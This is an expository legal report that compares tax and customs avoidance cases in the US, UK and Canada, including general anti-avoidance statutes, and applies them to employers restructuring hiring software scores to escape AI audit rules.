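An employer that lowers the weight of a software score from 50% to 40% to avoid New York City's audit requirement is doing what taxpayers and importers have done for well over a century. Courts have often had to decide whether someone who arranges a transaction to fit the words of a rule should get its benefit. They have accepted some arrangements that everyone knew were meant to save tax, and rejected others even though every document was in order.

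The judges in these cases mostly tried to work out what the particular rule was for, which is a narrower question than the contest between form and substance that lawyers often describe. Legislators sometimes want a rule to depend on form.

### Avoidance, evasion and shams

Suppose the duty on dark sugar is lower than the duty on white. An importer who hides white sugar under a layer of dark, and declares the whole barrel as dark, commits evasion, which works only while the customs officer doesn't know the facts. An importer who orders sugar that is dark all the way through, because the duty is lower, practises avoidance, which should still work even if the officer knows everything.

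Avoidance can also fail. If a court decides that the rule doesn't cover the arrangement, the taxpayer owes the full tax, even if they didn't lie to anyone.

A sham is closer to evasion. In *Ramsay (W T) Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1981), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, Lord Wilberforce defined a sham as a document or transaction that is presented as one thing but is in fact another. An employer's policy of giving the interview as much weight as the software score is a sham in this sense if its recruiters actually hire in order of score. American judges use the word more loosely. Wilberforce quoted a 1960 case in which the US Supreme Court called a set of loans a sham because the taxpayer could gain nothing of substance from them except a deduction.

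Most avoidance cases involve no sham in the British sense, so they depend on how the court reads the rule. A judge can read it literally, going only by the meaning of the words, or purposively, reading the words in light of what the legislature was trying to achieve. The two methods usually give the same answer, but they can differ when someone designs a transaction to satisfy only the words.

### Sugar taxed by its colour

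In the 1870s the United States taxed imported sugar by its colour. Customs officers compared each shipment with the Dutch standard, a set of sealed glass bottles containing sugar in numbered shades from dark to nearly white. Before a 25% surcharge, the duty was 1.75 cents a pound on sugar no lighter than number 7, 2 cents on the next band and 2.25 cents on the one after that. Colour had been a fair guide to quality because darker sugar usually contained more molasses.

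By 1879 manufacturers with vacuum pans and centrifuges could make strong sugar that was also dark. The Treasury told its officers to test shipments with a polariscope, an instrument that measures sugar content, and to move dark sugar into a higher band if it was too pure for its colour. Moving a million pounds of sugar up one band cost the importer $3,125, and moving it up two cost $6,250. The importers S. & W. Welsh sued to get the difference back.

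Sugar importers won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Merritt v. Welsh* (1882). Justice Bradley wrote for the majority that Congress could have chosen a chemical test for the duty but had clearly chosen colour. Even if Congress had wrongly believed that colour always indicated quality, the Treasury and the courts could not substitute a different test. Bradley accepted that manufacturers might be darkening sugar on purpose, and said that every manufacturer makes goods to avoid high duties if it can do so without hurting their sale. He saw no fraud as long as the importer deceived nobody, and Congress could change the law if it disliked the result.

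Justice Matthews and one colleague dissented. He read "Dutch standard in color" as the colour that sugar of a certain quality acquires when made in a certain way, so a matching shade produced with an additive was a counterfeit. Bradley's majority opinion had left open whether it would be fraud to colour sugar after manufacture. Matthews argued that if colour alone mattered, the timing should make no difference, and an importer could simply paint the grains. The line between colouring during and after manufacture was thin in this case, since the government had offered to prove that molasses went into the pan after the sugar had formed but before the final stage of processing.

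Congress took up Bradley's suggestion. The Tariff Act of 1883 taxed the darker grades by their polariscope reading and kept colour as the test only for sugar lighter than number 13. In a later case before the U.S. Supreme Court, a customs appraiser testified that officials and importers had agreed to base the duty on the same test that settled the sale price. An importer has little reason to push down a reading if a low reading also means a lower price. Colour had become easy to exploit because buyers no longer cared much about it. The form of a software output is easy to exploit for the same reason if recruiters care whom to interview and not whether they see a number or a flag.

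### A gardener's wages and a six-day company

In 1935 the highest courts of Britain and the United States each ruled on a tax-planning arrangement and reached opposite results.

The British case concerned surtax, an additional tax on high incomes. A taxpayer could subtract annual payments owed under a contract, but not the wages of household staff. In 1930 the Duke of Westminster signed deeds promising weekly sums to many of his employees. One was Frank Allman, who had been his gardener for more than 27 years. Allman's deed gave him 38 shillings a week for seven years, provided both men lived that long, whether or not he did any more work. The duke's solicitors explained in a letter that Allman could still claim full wages on top, but that they expected him to accept only enough to bring the total up to his old pay. One judge assumed that his old wage was 60 shillings. On that figure, Allman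 now received 38 shillings under the deed and 22 as wages, so his total pay didn't change. The tax commissioners found that the 38 shillings were "in substance" still wages.

In *Inland Revenue Comrs v Duke of Westminster* (1935), the House of Lords allowed the deduction by four votes to one. Lord Tomlin wrote that "every man is entitled if he can to order his affairs" so as to pay less tax. He rejected the idea that a court could ignore the parties' legal rights and tax some other transaction it considered the real one. In his view, the substance of the arrangement was the rights and duties it created, and these were genuine. If Allman had left to work for a neighbour, the duke would still have owed him £98 16s a year. Lord Macmillan doubted that many employers would take that risk.

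Lord Atkin dissented, but he agreed that the court must not go beyond the legal effect of the documents. He thought the solicitors' letter was itself a contract, since they had signed it over a contract stamp and asked Allman to sign it too. On his reading, Allman still earned 60 shillings a week and had agreed to take 38 of them through the deed. Atkin allowed the deduction for Detmar Blow, an employee with £2,000 a year who had a deed but apparently no letter. All five judges therefore accepted that the duke could act purely to save tax, but they disagreed about what the letter meant.

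In the American case, Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. The law let shareholders receive stock tax-free in a "reorganization", which it defined to include a transfer of assets from one company to another under the same owners' control. On September 18, 1928, Gregory set up the Averill Corporation. Three days later her company transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own stock to her. On September 24 she dissolved Averill, received the Monitor shares and sold them for $133,333.33. After subtracting part of her original cost, she reported a capital gain of $76,007.88. The tax authority treated the whole sale price as a dividend.

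In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that Gregory had satisfied every element of the definition. It also agreed that taxpayers may lawfully reduce their taxes, and it set her motive aside. It still ruled against her, finding that the transaction was not "the thing which the statute intended". The transfer had to be part of a plan to reorganize a corporate business, but this plan had nothing to do with any business, and Averill did nothing except pass on the shares.

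The two courts disagreed less than the results suggest. The duke took on a debt that could last seven years, and he would have owed it even if his tax plan had failed. Gregory ended up with shares she could have received directly, and the company she had created to transfer them was dissolved within a week.

### Steps that cancel each other out

Ramsay, a farming company, had made a taxable gain of £187,977 and bought a ready-made scheme to produce a matching loss. On February 23, 1973, it made two loans of £218,750 each, at 11% interest, to Caithmead, a company set up for the scheme. Ramsay had a one-time right to lower the interest rate on one loan and raise the rate on the other by the same amount. A week later it cut one rate to zero and raised the other to 22%. It then sold the 22% loan for £391,481, a gain of £172,731, and claimed this gain was exempt because the law didn't tax a lender's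 profit on an ordinary debt.

Ramsay had also paid £185,034 for Caithmead's shares. Caithmead had received £622,534 from the shares and the loans, but paying off the two loans cost about £610,000, which left the shares worth very little. Ramsay sold them for £9,387 and claimed a loss of £175,647 to set against its original gain. Together, the two results left it only £2,916 worse off, apart from fees. A finance house had supplied the money for the loans and got it back at the end.

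Every step was genuine and had its stated legal effect. The House of Lords nevertheless ruled against the company. Lord Wilberforce wrote that a court doesn't have to examine each step in isolation when the parties planned the steps as a whole. Looking at the whole, he found neither a gain nor a loss. The legislation taxed real gains and allowed for real losses, and it didn't cover a loss that a planned gain was bound to cancel. He still accepted the Duke of Westminster's case, but wrote that "it must not be overstated or overextended".

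Ramsay's lawyers argued, much as Bradley had about sugar, that only the legislature should close such gaps. Wilberforce answered that courts need not stand still while avoidance techniques improve. If they did, he said, other taxpayers would bear the lost revenue, or Parliament would have to spend its time on one scheme after another. Congress could repair the sugar duty with a single change because it had a better test ready, but Parliament had no such substitute for the concept of a loss, and promoters could keep inventing ways to manufacture losses.

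American judges reach similar results through the step transaction doctrine, which treats formally separate steps as one transaction when they belong to a single plan. *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (1982), a federal appeals court decision, sets out three tests. Under the binding commitment test, a court combines the steps if the taxpayer was legally bound to take the later ones when it took the first. Under the end result test, a court combines them if the taxpayer planned them all from the outset to reach a particular outcome. Under the mutual interdependence test, a court combines them if some would have been pointless without the others. Ramsay had no contractual duty to finish its scheme, so the binding commitment test would not have covered it, but the other two would have.

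*Furniss v Dawson* (1984) extended the British approach to a transaction with a real commercial result. The shareholders of two family companies had found a buyer for their shares. To defer the tax, they first exchanged the shares for shares in an Isle of Man company, which then sold the family companies' shares to the buyer. According to ACCA, the accountants' association, the House of Lords unanimously treated the steps as one sale. For this treatment, Lord Brightman required a planned series of steps, including one with no business purpose other than saving tax. The plan need not be in a binding contract, according to a passage from the judgment reproduced by Tax Management India.

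The same issue could arise under an AI law if a vendor scored applicants overnight and sold only a program that looks up the results, as an earlier section described. A court that followed *Furniss* would probably treat the scoring and the lookup as one system, because the lookup program is useless without the scores.

### Real transactions with a tax advantage

Many business deals have a genuine purpose but take a form chosen partly for tax reasons. In *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978), a bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, wanted a new headquarters, but banking regulations prevented it from financing and owning the building in the usual way. The Frank Lyon Company bought the building for $7.64 million, using $500,000 of its own money and a mortgage for the rest, and leased it back to the bank for rent that matched the mortgage payments. Lyon claimed an owner's deductions for depreciation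 and interest, while the government argued that Lyon had only passed a loan through to the bank.

The US Supreme Court ruled for Lyon by seven votes to two. Lyon alone was liable on the mortgage, the parties were independent of one another, and banking regulation had given them a reason for the arrangement apart from tax. The Court said the government should respect a transaction like this, which had "economic substance" and wasn't shaped solely by tax avoidance.

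Lower courts turned this reasoning into a two-part inquiry. They asked whether the taxpayer had a business purpose besides saving tax, and whether the transaction changed the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax savings, for example by offering a reasonable chance of profit. *Rice's Toyota World v. Commissioner* (1985), from another appeals court, is an early example. Courts disagreed about whether a transaction had to pass both parts, and Congress later wrote its own version into the tax code. Neither part directly addresses the purpose of the particular deduction, so a deal with no business purpose can still be what a legislature wanted to encourage.

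The British courts moved back towards focusing on the particular rule at issue. *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson* (2004), a House of Lords case, concerned a pipeline that the Irish gas company Bord Gáis Éireann had built from Scotland to Ireland. On December 31, 1993, the company sold most of the pipeline to a leasing company in the Barclays group for about £91 million and leased it back for more than 31 years. The law gave a tax allowance to a trader that spent capital on equipment for its trade and owned the equipment as a result. The tax authority objected that the purchase money had moved in something like a circle, because Bord Gáis had to leave it on deposit as security.

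The leasing company won in *Barclays Mercantile Business Finance Ltd v Mawson* (Miller 2004, *Please, Re-Lease Me …!*). The allowance required the lessor to spend money on equipment and own it, so it didn't matter what the seller did with the money. In an often-quoted passage, the judges reduced the whole subject to whether the provision, on its true construction, applies to the facts. *Ramsay* was therefore an example of purposive interpretation, not a separate power to strike down avoidance.

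An earlier ruling, *MacNiven v Westmoreland Investments Ltd* (2001), had supported the same conclusion. A company owed interest to a pension scheme, which lent it the money to pay and immediately got the money back. The company could deduct the interest only once it had "paid" it, and the judges held that it had, because the payment discharged the debt.

The narrower approach doesn't always favour taxpayers. On the day they ruled for Barclays, the same five judges rejected a scheme by the insurer Scottish Provident. The scheme used a pair of options over government bonds, which the insurer expected to cancel each other out. Its designers had included a small chance that only one side would exercise its option. The judges ignored that chance because it had no commercial significance, and found that the options taken together gave no real entitlement to the bonds.

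### Mortgages that differed only in law

Sometimes a legislature relies on form because it is easy for officials to check. US law, for example, generally doesn't tax yearly changes in the value of property. An owner reports the gain or loss after selling the property or exchanging it for something "materially different". Officials therefore don't have to value everyone's property each year, and exchanges are easy to detect.

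When interest rates rose sharply in the late 1970s, old low-interest mortgages lost value. Savings and loan associations, which specialized in home loans, could have sold these mortgages and deducted the losses. But their regulator's accounting rules would also have made them record the losses in their books, which might have put many at risk of closure. In June 1980 the regulator announced that they did not have to record a loss if they swapped mortgages for "substantially identical" ones. It listed ten criteria for such mortgages, including having the same interest rate and being on homes in the same state.

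On December 31, 1980, Cottage Savings, an association whose loans were mostly in the Cincinnati area, exchanged 90% interests in 252 mortgages for 90% interests in 305 others. Each package was worth about $4.5 million, but the interests Cottage gave up had a face value of about $6.9 million. It claimed a tax deduction of $2,447,091. Cottage needed the two sets of mortgages to be materially different for its deduction but substantially identical for its accounts.

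The tax authority argued that the mortgages were economic substitutes, and that a difference counted only if the parties, the mortgage market and the regulator would regard it as material. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this by seven votes to two in *Cottage Savings Association v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1991). It held that properties are materially different if they give their owners legally distinct entitlements. These loans did so because they had different borrowers and were secured by different homes. The tax authority's test would have defeated the aim of keeping the rule simple, because officials would have had to identify the relevant market and regulator and then work out what each would think. Congress had also written a separate provision to postpone tax on some swaps of similar property, which would have been unnecessary if such swaps never counted as exchanges.

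Justice Blackmun, who had written the *Frank Lyon* opinion, dissented. He thought a difference was material only if it could influence a decision, which is close to this report's idea of functional equivalence for software outputs. The lenders had matched the loans by computer and made no credit checks on the ones they received, and the closing schedules didn't name the borrowers. On these facts Blackmun was surely right that the lenders didn't care which mortgages they got.

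The majority's answer is still reasonable for this rule. Cottage's mortgages had lost value, and the swap affected only when it could deduct the loss. Ramsay had manufactured a loss that nobody had suffered. Accepting a formal test therefore did less damage in *Cottage Savings* than it would have done in *Ramsay*, though it let Cottage choose a convenient year for the deduction.

### Vans with disposable seats

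The United States charged a duty of 25% on imported vehicles for transporting goods and 2.5% on vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". On a van valued at $20,000, the difference was $4,500. Ford built its Transit Connect vans in Turkey and shipped all of them with a second row of seats. For customers who had ordered cargo vans, a contractor at the port unbolted the seats and covered the space with a floor panel. Removing the seats took less than a minute, and Ford scrapped them.

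Ford relied on an established principle that customs officers classify goods in the condition in which they arrive. The trade court agreed that Ford's cheap seats still counted as seats. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that decision in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019). It kept the principle but held that "designed" means intended or planned, so the tariff's own wording made Ford's plans relevant.

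Those plans were easy to prove. The seats had no headrests, fewer of the wires that support a passenger's back, and cheaper fabric. Ford had done no consumer testing on them, had built every van to order, and had hired the contractor in advance to discard all the seats. Its brochures described the vehicles as cargo vans. Some features favoured Ford, including a chassis shared with the Ford Focus and side doors that met passenger safety standards, but the court found that they didn't outweigh the rest. In 1994 the same court had classified the Nissan Pathfinder as a passenger vehicle under the same wording. Nissan had based the Pathfinder partly on a truck, but had designed and marketed it largely for family use.

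A small difference in a tariff's wording can change which evidence counts. Intention mattered for Ford's vans because customs had to decide on their principal purpose. In 1998, an importer argued that its bicycles belonged in a category for bicycles "not designed for use with" wide tyres, because it had planned them for narrow tyres and shipped them that way. Because of the word "not", the court considered whether the bicycles could physically take wide tyres, and the importer lost.

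The judges didn't hold it against Ford that it wanted to pay less duty. They also left undecided the government's alternative argument that the seats were a "disguise or artifice". Customs Law's *CAFC Orders U-Turn in Ford Transit Case* (2019), a post on a customs lawyer's blog, stressed that tariff engineering, or designing a product to qualify for a lower duty, remains lawful. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States*, the business group urged the Supreme Court to review the decision as a departure from settled principles, but the Court declined in June 2020. In 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle the Justice Department's claims for civil penalties over the vans, without a finding of liability. A company that plans to defend its design as lawful avoidance may therefore still be accused of something close to evasion.

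### What predicts the winner

The sugar and van cases are the most useful to compare, because both importers gave their goods a feature that served little purpose after customs. The colour of raw sugar didn't matter once it was refined, and the contractor threw away Ford's seats. The sugar importer won because Congress had taxed sugar by its colour, while Ford lost because Congress had taxed vehicles by the use their makers designed them for. The table sets out the main cases in the same way.

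| Case | What the rule turned on | What remained afterwards | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Merritt* (1882) | Colour of the sugar | Dark sugar | Importer |
| *Gregory* (1935) | Reorganization of a business | No new business | Government |
| *Westminster* (1935) | Annual payments owed under a contract | A debt of up to seven years | Taxpayer |
| *Frank Lyon* (1978) | Ownership of the building | A mortgage on which Lyon alone was liable | Taxpayer |
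| *Ramsay* (1981) | A loss | Almost no change except fees | Government |
| *Cottage Savings* (1991) | Exchange for materially different property | Loans to different borrowers | Taxpayer |
| *Barclays Mercantile* (2004) | Spending on equipment and owning it | Ownership of the pipeline | Taxpayer |
| *Ford* (2019) | What the vehicle was principally for | A cargo van | Government |

When a rule refers to something that an officer can see or a lawyer can read in a contract, such as a colour, a debt or a legal title, courts usually accept that feature if it is genuine. If the rule instead refers to a purpose or an economic result, courts look at what remained after the arrangement was complete. The taxpayer tends to lose if nothing remained, or if what remained was what the legislature meant to tax.

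This pattern is easier to see afterwards than in advance. In every case in the table except *Merritt*, a lower court or tribunal had decided the other way. *Gregory* also fits awkwardly, because the statute's definition of a reorganization was about as technical as the sugar law's colour test. The Court found its purpose in the nearby phrase "plan of reorganization". A stricter court could have declined to, as the majority in the sugar case did when the government pointed to other sections of the law that mentioned "true quality". The pattern also comes from famous appeals, which are probably close cases more often than ordinary disputes are.

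AI laws contain both kinds of wording. New York City's list of simplified outputs is closer to a customs rule based on colour, since an examiner can see whether a tool produces a score. The city's test of whether a score outweighs every other criterion is harder to classify, because a court could read "weight" as either nominal or effective. The FDA's exemption depends partly on whether the maker intends doctors to rely primarily on the software, so a company's brochures and market research could count against it, as Ford's did.

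An employer or vendor also could not rely on *Merritt* as safely as a taxpayer could. Judges have traditionally required clear words before they tax anyone, as Wilberforce noted even while ruling against Ramsay. US courts often read civil rights and consumer protection laws more broadly, in favour of the people they were meant to protect. Under a hiring law, a court would probably be less sympathetic to a vendor that replaces a score with warm and neutral summaries than the courts were to the sugar importers under a tariff.

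## Statutes that deny a benefit to arrangements made to avoid tax

Judges developed most of these doctrines without a statute, so their authority to do so was open to challenge. In 2004 a US trial court wrote that setting aside a transaction that complied with the tax code would violate the separation of powers. An appeals court vacated that decision, but concern about the trial court's view helped persuade Congress to add the economic substance doctrine to the code in 2010, as the judges noted in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). Canada had already enacted a general anti-avoidance rule in 1988, and the United Kingdom enacted one in 2013. Under such a rule, a taxpayer can satisfy the wording of every other provision and still lose a benefit if the arrangement was made to obtain it against the law's purpose.

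### The American two-part test

Under section 7701(o) of the US tax code, a transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it. Effects on federal income tax don't count towards either part. The section settled a disagreement among the courts about whether both parts were required.

A taxpayer who relies on a chance of profit also has to show that the present value of the expected pre-tax profit is substantial in relation to the present value of the expected tax savings. A deal expected to earn $20,000 and save $1 million in tax would presumably fail. The section gives no percentage, so it is harder to say whether a deal expected to earn $200,000 with the same tax savings would pass.

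*Patel v. Commissioner* (2025) was the U.S. Tax Court's first ruling on when the 2010 provision applies. Sunil Patel, a Texas eye surgeon, set up two "microcaptives", small companies that insured his own businesses. The businesses deducted the premiums, and the microcaptives owed no tax on premium income up to $1.2 million a year, a limit that later rose to $2.2 million. Over four years the businesses paid the microcaptives just over $4.5 million, while still buying ordinary insurance against many of the same risks for $68,000 to $106,000 a year. Each microcaptive put 51% of its premiums into a shared pool and got much of the money back within a year. The judges found that the money had moved in a circle and that the Patels' economic position had not meaningfully changed.

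The penalty for a transaction without economic substance is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction. Taxpayers can escape some other penalties by showing reasonable cause and good faith, for example that they relied on a competent, independent adviser, but Congress ruled out that defence for this one. The Patels understated their 2014 tax by $484,420, so the penalty would be $96,884 at 20% or $193,768 at 40%. The court upheld the 40% rate for 2014 and 2015.

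### When the doctrine is "relevant"

The two-part test applies only when the economic substance doctrine is "relevant" to a transaction, and judges must decide relevance as if Congress had never passed the section. This is awkward because no court before 2010 had used that word in deciding whether to apply the doctrine.

All 18 Tax Court judges who took part in *Patel* agreed that whether the doctrine is relevant is a separate question, which a court must answer before applying the two-part test. They answered it by looking at how courts had treated similar transactions. Courts had often applied the doctrine to insurance, including in a 1995 case about a company that insured itself through a thinly funded subsidiary in Bermuda, so the judges found it relevant to the Patels.

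The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a different approach in April 2026. Liberty Global, a US telecommunications company, stood to gain $2.4 billion by selling its stake in a Belgian business to its own British parent. In December 2018, in a plan called Project Soy, it took three preliminary steps that gave the Belgian company about $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. US law lets a seller treat such a gain as a dividend, up to the amount of the foreign company's earnings, and then deduct it. Normally Liberty Global would have owed tax on those earnings. But that tax applied only if the foreign company still had a US shareholder on the last day of its tax year, and by then Liberty Global had sold its stake. The plan took four days, and the company later sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

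Liberty Global admitted that the three steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose besides tax. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, because it had followed the code mechanically and had used ordinary steps such as forming a corporation. Two of the three judges held that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers use the code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. They reasoned that if ordinary steps were exempt, advisers would protect any scheme by including a few. They accepted that Congress can choose to reward transactions with no economic substance, as it did with a special type of company for exporters, but found no sign that it had done so here.

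Judge Eid dissented, arguing that the doctrine is relevant only when the wording of the tax provision depends on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive, as words such as "loss", "interest" and "owner" do. She thought it wouldn't cover a provision that lets a business choose its own tax classification, or a case like *Cottage Savings*, where nobody doubted that the loss was real. She wrote that the majority had given the government "a blank check". In August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case, with three judges dissenting. Eid wrote their dissent and cited *Patel* in support.

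*Patel* supports Eid on whether relevance is a separate question, but its support is less clear on how to answer that question. The Tax Court looked for earlier cases about the same kind of transaction, while Eid would look at the words of the provision. A new kind of scheme has no earlier cases, but the Tax Court said judges keep the flexibility they had before 2010 to identify new contexts. Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) supports the majority, arguing that the section only clarified a doctrine judges already applied. The question remains unsettled, and the Patels have asked the Fifth Circuit, another appeals court, to overturn the Tax Court's decision (Lucero, *Eye Doctor Appeals Microcaptive Tax Payments At 5th Circ*, 2026).

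### Canada's test of abuse

Section 245 of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (Department of Justice Canada) has three elements. First, there must be a tax benefit. KPU's textbook chapter *ITA research and Tax Payable* notes that there almost always is one when the government brings a challenge. Second, the benefit must come from an avoidance transaction, meaning one for which the tax benefit was a main purpose. Third, the transaction must misuse a provision or abuse the tax law read as a whole. Duff's *The Interpretive Exercise under the General Anti-Avoidance Rule* examines how courts have interpreted this third element, which decides most of the difficult cases.

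The Supreme Court of Canada first applied the rule in *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co. v. Canada* (2005). A lender had bought a fleet of trailers for $120 million, mostly with borrowed money, and leased them back to the seller through an intermediary. It had little at risk but claimed depreciation on the full price. The Court unanimously allowed the claim because the depreciation rules depended on "cost", which meant the price paid. British judges had accepted a similar pipeline lease a year earlier in *Barclays Mercantile*.

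The government won *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) in the Supreme Court of Canada. A struggling drug research company had about $90 million of unused losses and tax credits. Under Canadian law, a company generally can't carry its losses into a new business after someone acquires control of it, and control usually means a majority of the votes. Outside investors gave the company a new investment business and most of its new money, but did not acquire a voting majority. The company then used nearly $65 million of the losses and credits against its new income, according to Law360's *Supreme Court of Canada upholds taxman's GAAR crackdown on offensive corporate loss*.

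The trial judge found avoidance but no abuse, and an appeals court disagreed. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the government, seven to one. According to EY's summary, the court reasoned that Parliament wanted to stop unrelated investors from buying a company to use its losses, and that these investors had achieved that result.

"Cost" and "control" are both technical terms. The Court accepted the technical meaning of "cost" but looked beyond that of "control", treating a voting majority as a marker for something harder to define, the takeover of a company for its losses. New York City's hiring law uses the weight of a software score in a similar way. An employer that reduces the weight from 50% to 40% and keeps hiring the same people is in much the same position as investors who buy just under half the votes.

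Parliament made the rule tougher in 2024. Previously, a transaction escaped if its primary purpose was a genuine one other than tax. Now the rule can apply if obtaining the tax benefit was "one of the main purposes", according to the text published by the Department of Justice Canada. Parliament also added a preamble, a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit, and an economic substance test, which Barrett Tax Law describes as a factor in the analysis of abuse. A serious lack of economic substance now tends to indicate abuse but doesn't prove it, so a court could still allow a transaction like Canada Trustco's, although the taxpayer would have more to explain.

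### The British double reasonableness test

The British rule, in Part 5 of the Finance Act 2013, is narrower. It applies to "tax arrangements", meaning those for which it is reasonable to conclude that getting a tax advantage was a main purpose. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, can cancel the advantage only if the arrangements are abusive, meaning that entering into them "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions.

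Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test because the word "reasonable" appears twice. A judge who thinks a plan unreasonable must still consider whether somebody else could reasonably disagree. Even if seven out of ten experienced tax advisers consider a plan unacceptable, the rule doesn't apply if the other three have a sensible basis for accepting it.

The act lists circumstances that judges should consider, including whether the results fit the principles and policy behind the tax provisions, whether the plan involved contrived or abnormal steps, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. If the plan followed an established practice that HMRC had accepted, that counts in the taxpayer's favour.

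Before using the rule, HMRC must normally refer the case to an advisory panel of people from outside HMRC. Three members consider the documents and give an opinion on whether the plan was a reasonable course of action. Neither HMRC nor a court has to follow the opinion, but both must take it into account. Courts must also consider HMRC's guidance on the rule, which the panel approves. The opinions and guidance give judges an outside view of what is normal in tax planning, but the panel hears no witnesses and relies on what HMRC and the taxpayer submit. Parliament added a penalty in 2016, set at 60% of the tax advantage that HMRC cancels.

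### Gregory's plan under the three statutes

Evelyn Gregory tried to turn a dividend into a capital gain by passing shares through a company that lasted less than a week. She would probably lose under all three statutes.

In the United States, the doctrine's relevance to Gregory's arrangement would be easy to establish, since the doctrine began with her case. Even Judge Eid accepts that it applied, because the word "reorganization" required a real reorganization. Gregory would fail both parts of the test. Apart from tax, she ended up where she would have been if her company had given her the shares directly, and she had no purpose for the temporary company besides tax.

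A Canadian court would compare Gregory's tax bill with the tax on a direct dividend, find a benefit, and conclude that saving tax was a main purpose. It would then have to determine why the legislature exempted reorganizations from tax. The US Supreme Court decided in 1935 that the exemption was for restructuring a business. If a Canadian judge found the purpose unclear, Gregory would keep the benefit, because the Court in *Canada Trustco* resolved such doubts in the taxpayer's favor. Since 2024, her transaction's lack of economic substance would also count against her.

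In Britain, HMRC would call the six-day company a contrived step. Gregory could reply that the specialist tribunal that first heard her case ruled in her favour, but this would be limited support because the tribunal decided only that the plan fitted the wording of the law. HMRC would still have to persuade a court that nobody could reasonably regard the plan as reasonable.

The statutes would differ more in their results if Gregory's new company had held the shares for three years, hired a manager and bought other investments before she dissolved it. In Britain she would probably win, because some reasonable advisers would accept a plan like that. In Canada the result would depend on whether creating a small investment company was the kind of reorganization the law was meant to help. In the United States she could still lose, even though her economic position had changed, if her letters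 showed that her only aim was to lower her tax.

| | United States | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of purpose | Taxpayer needs a substantial non-tax purpose | Tax benefit was a main purpose | Tax advantage was a main purpose |
| Main further test | Meaningful change in economic position | Misuse or abuse of the tax law | No reasonable view that the plan was reasonable |
| Who must prove the further test | Usually the taxpayer | Government | Government |
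| Penalty | 20% of unpaid tax, or 40% if undisclosed | 25% of the benefit | 60% of the advantage |

### Proof and evidence of purpose

In the US Tax Court, a taxpayer normally has to prove that the tax authority, the IRS, was wrong. The IRS has the burden of proof on any new ground it raises after the case has begun. In *Patel*, the IRS accepted the burden on economic substance, and the court said the evidence was ample regardless of who had the burden.

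In Canada, the taxpayer has to disprove the tax benefit and the avoidance purpose, and the government has to show abuse. This division makes sense because the taxpayer knows why it made the deal, while the government is better placed to explain what the law was for. In the UK, HMRC has to prove that the arrangements were abusive and that its adjustment to the tax bill is just and reasonable.

Most of the evidence of purpose in *Patel* came from the taxpayer's own files. Patel's assistant emailed to ask for "the max" he could pay into the microcaptive. The actuary changed premiums on request. An adviser wrote the business plan after Patel had decided to go ahead, and nobody had checked what ordinary insurers would charge for the same cover. Patel also formed his second microcaptive after learning that the IRS was examining others set up by the same lawyer. Liberty Global's records also hurt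 its case, since its staff and advisers had labelled the opportunity a "mismatch" and drafted sixteen versions of the plan.

Canadian and British courts judge purpose more objectively, by what someone could reasonably conclude from the facts. Private emails still help to prove that a taxpayer meant to avoid tax, but the taxpayer gains little by testifying to a different motive. Under a similar rule for hiring software, an email asking how much weight a score could have without requiring an audit would be strong evidence against the employer.

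### How often governments use these rules

The Tax Court first ruled on when the codified doctrine applies 15 years after Congress acted, and other decisions soon followed. In March 2026 a judge upheld a 40% penalty in another microcaptive case, according to Law360's *Microcaptive Structure Declared Noneconomic; Underpayment Penalties Upheld* (2026). In May the court approved a penalty at the same rate for Curtis Kadau, who part-owned a metal coating business (Bloomberg Tax's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026)). IRS examiners have been raising the doctrine more often, with little guidance on when it is relevant, according to the law firm Crowell's *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS 10th Circ. Win*. Decided cases don't show how often the threat of a 40% penalty leads taxpayers to settle or to abandon a plan.

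Canada's Supreme Court decided six cases under the country's general anti-avoidance rule between 2005 and 2023, and the government won four. Britain's advisory panel published its first opinion in 2017, four years after the British rule took effect. The panel found it unreasonable for a company to reward people with gold that they quickly sold for cash. The delay was partly because the rule covers only arrangements made after July 2013 and tax disputes take years.

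Governments often rely on a general rule for the period before they close a particular gap. In 2019 the US Treasury issued a regulation to stop plans like Liberty Global's, but a trial judge struck it down because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation. That left the economic substance doctrine as the government's main argument. Canada's Parliament has since passed a specific provision against the kind of plan used in *Deans Knight*, but the government needed the general rule for earlier transactions.

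### Disclosure and advance rulings

A tax authority can't apply these rules to an arrangement it doesn't know about. Large companies file thousands of pages, and a scheme that complies with the wording of the law may look like an ordinary deduction. Governments therefore require taxpayers, and often their advisers, to report arrangements with certain warning signs. In Canada these signs include a fee that depends on the tax saved and an adviser's demand for secrecy. The duty applies to transactions with saving tax as a main purpose, whether or not they are abusive. In Britain, promoters of certain schemes have had to report them since 2004, and their clients put a reference number on their tax returns.

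Disclosure also affects the penalty. The Tax Court explained in *Patel* that a taxpayer need not list every fact, but must give the IRS enough information to recognize a possible dispute. The Patels' returns did not reveal how the money moved, who was involved or how their advisers had calculated the premiums. In Canada, a taxpayer who reports a transaction can avoid the new penalty altogether, as well as the three extra years the government would otherwise have to reopen the tax bill.

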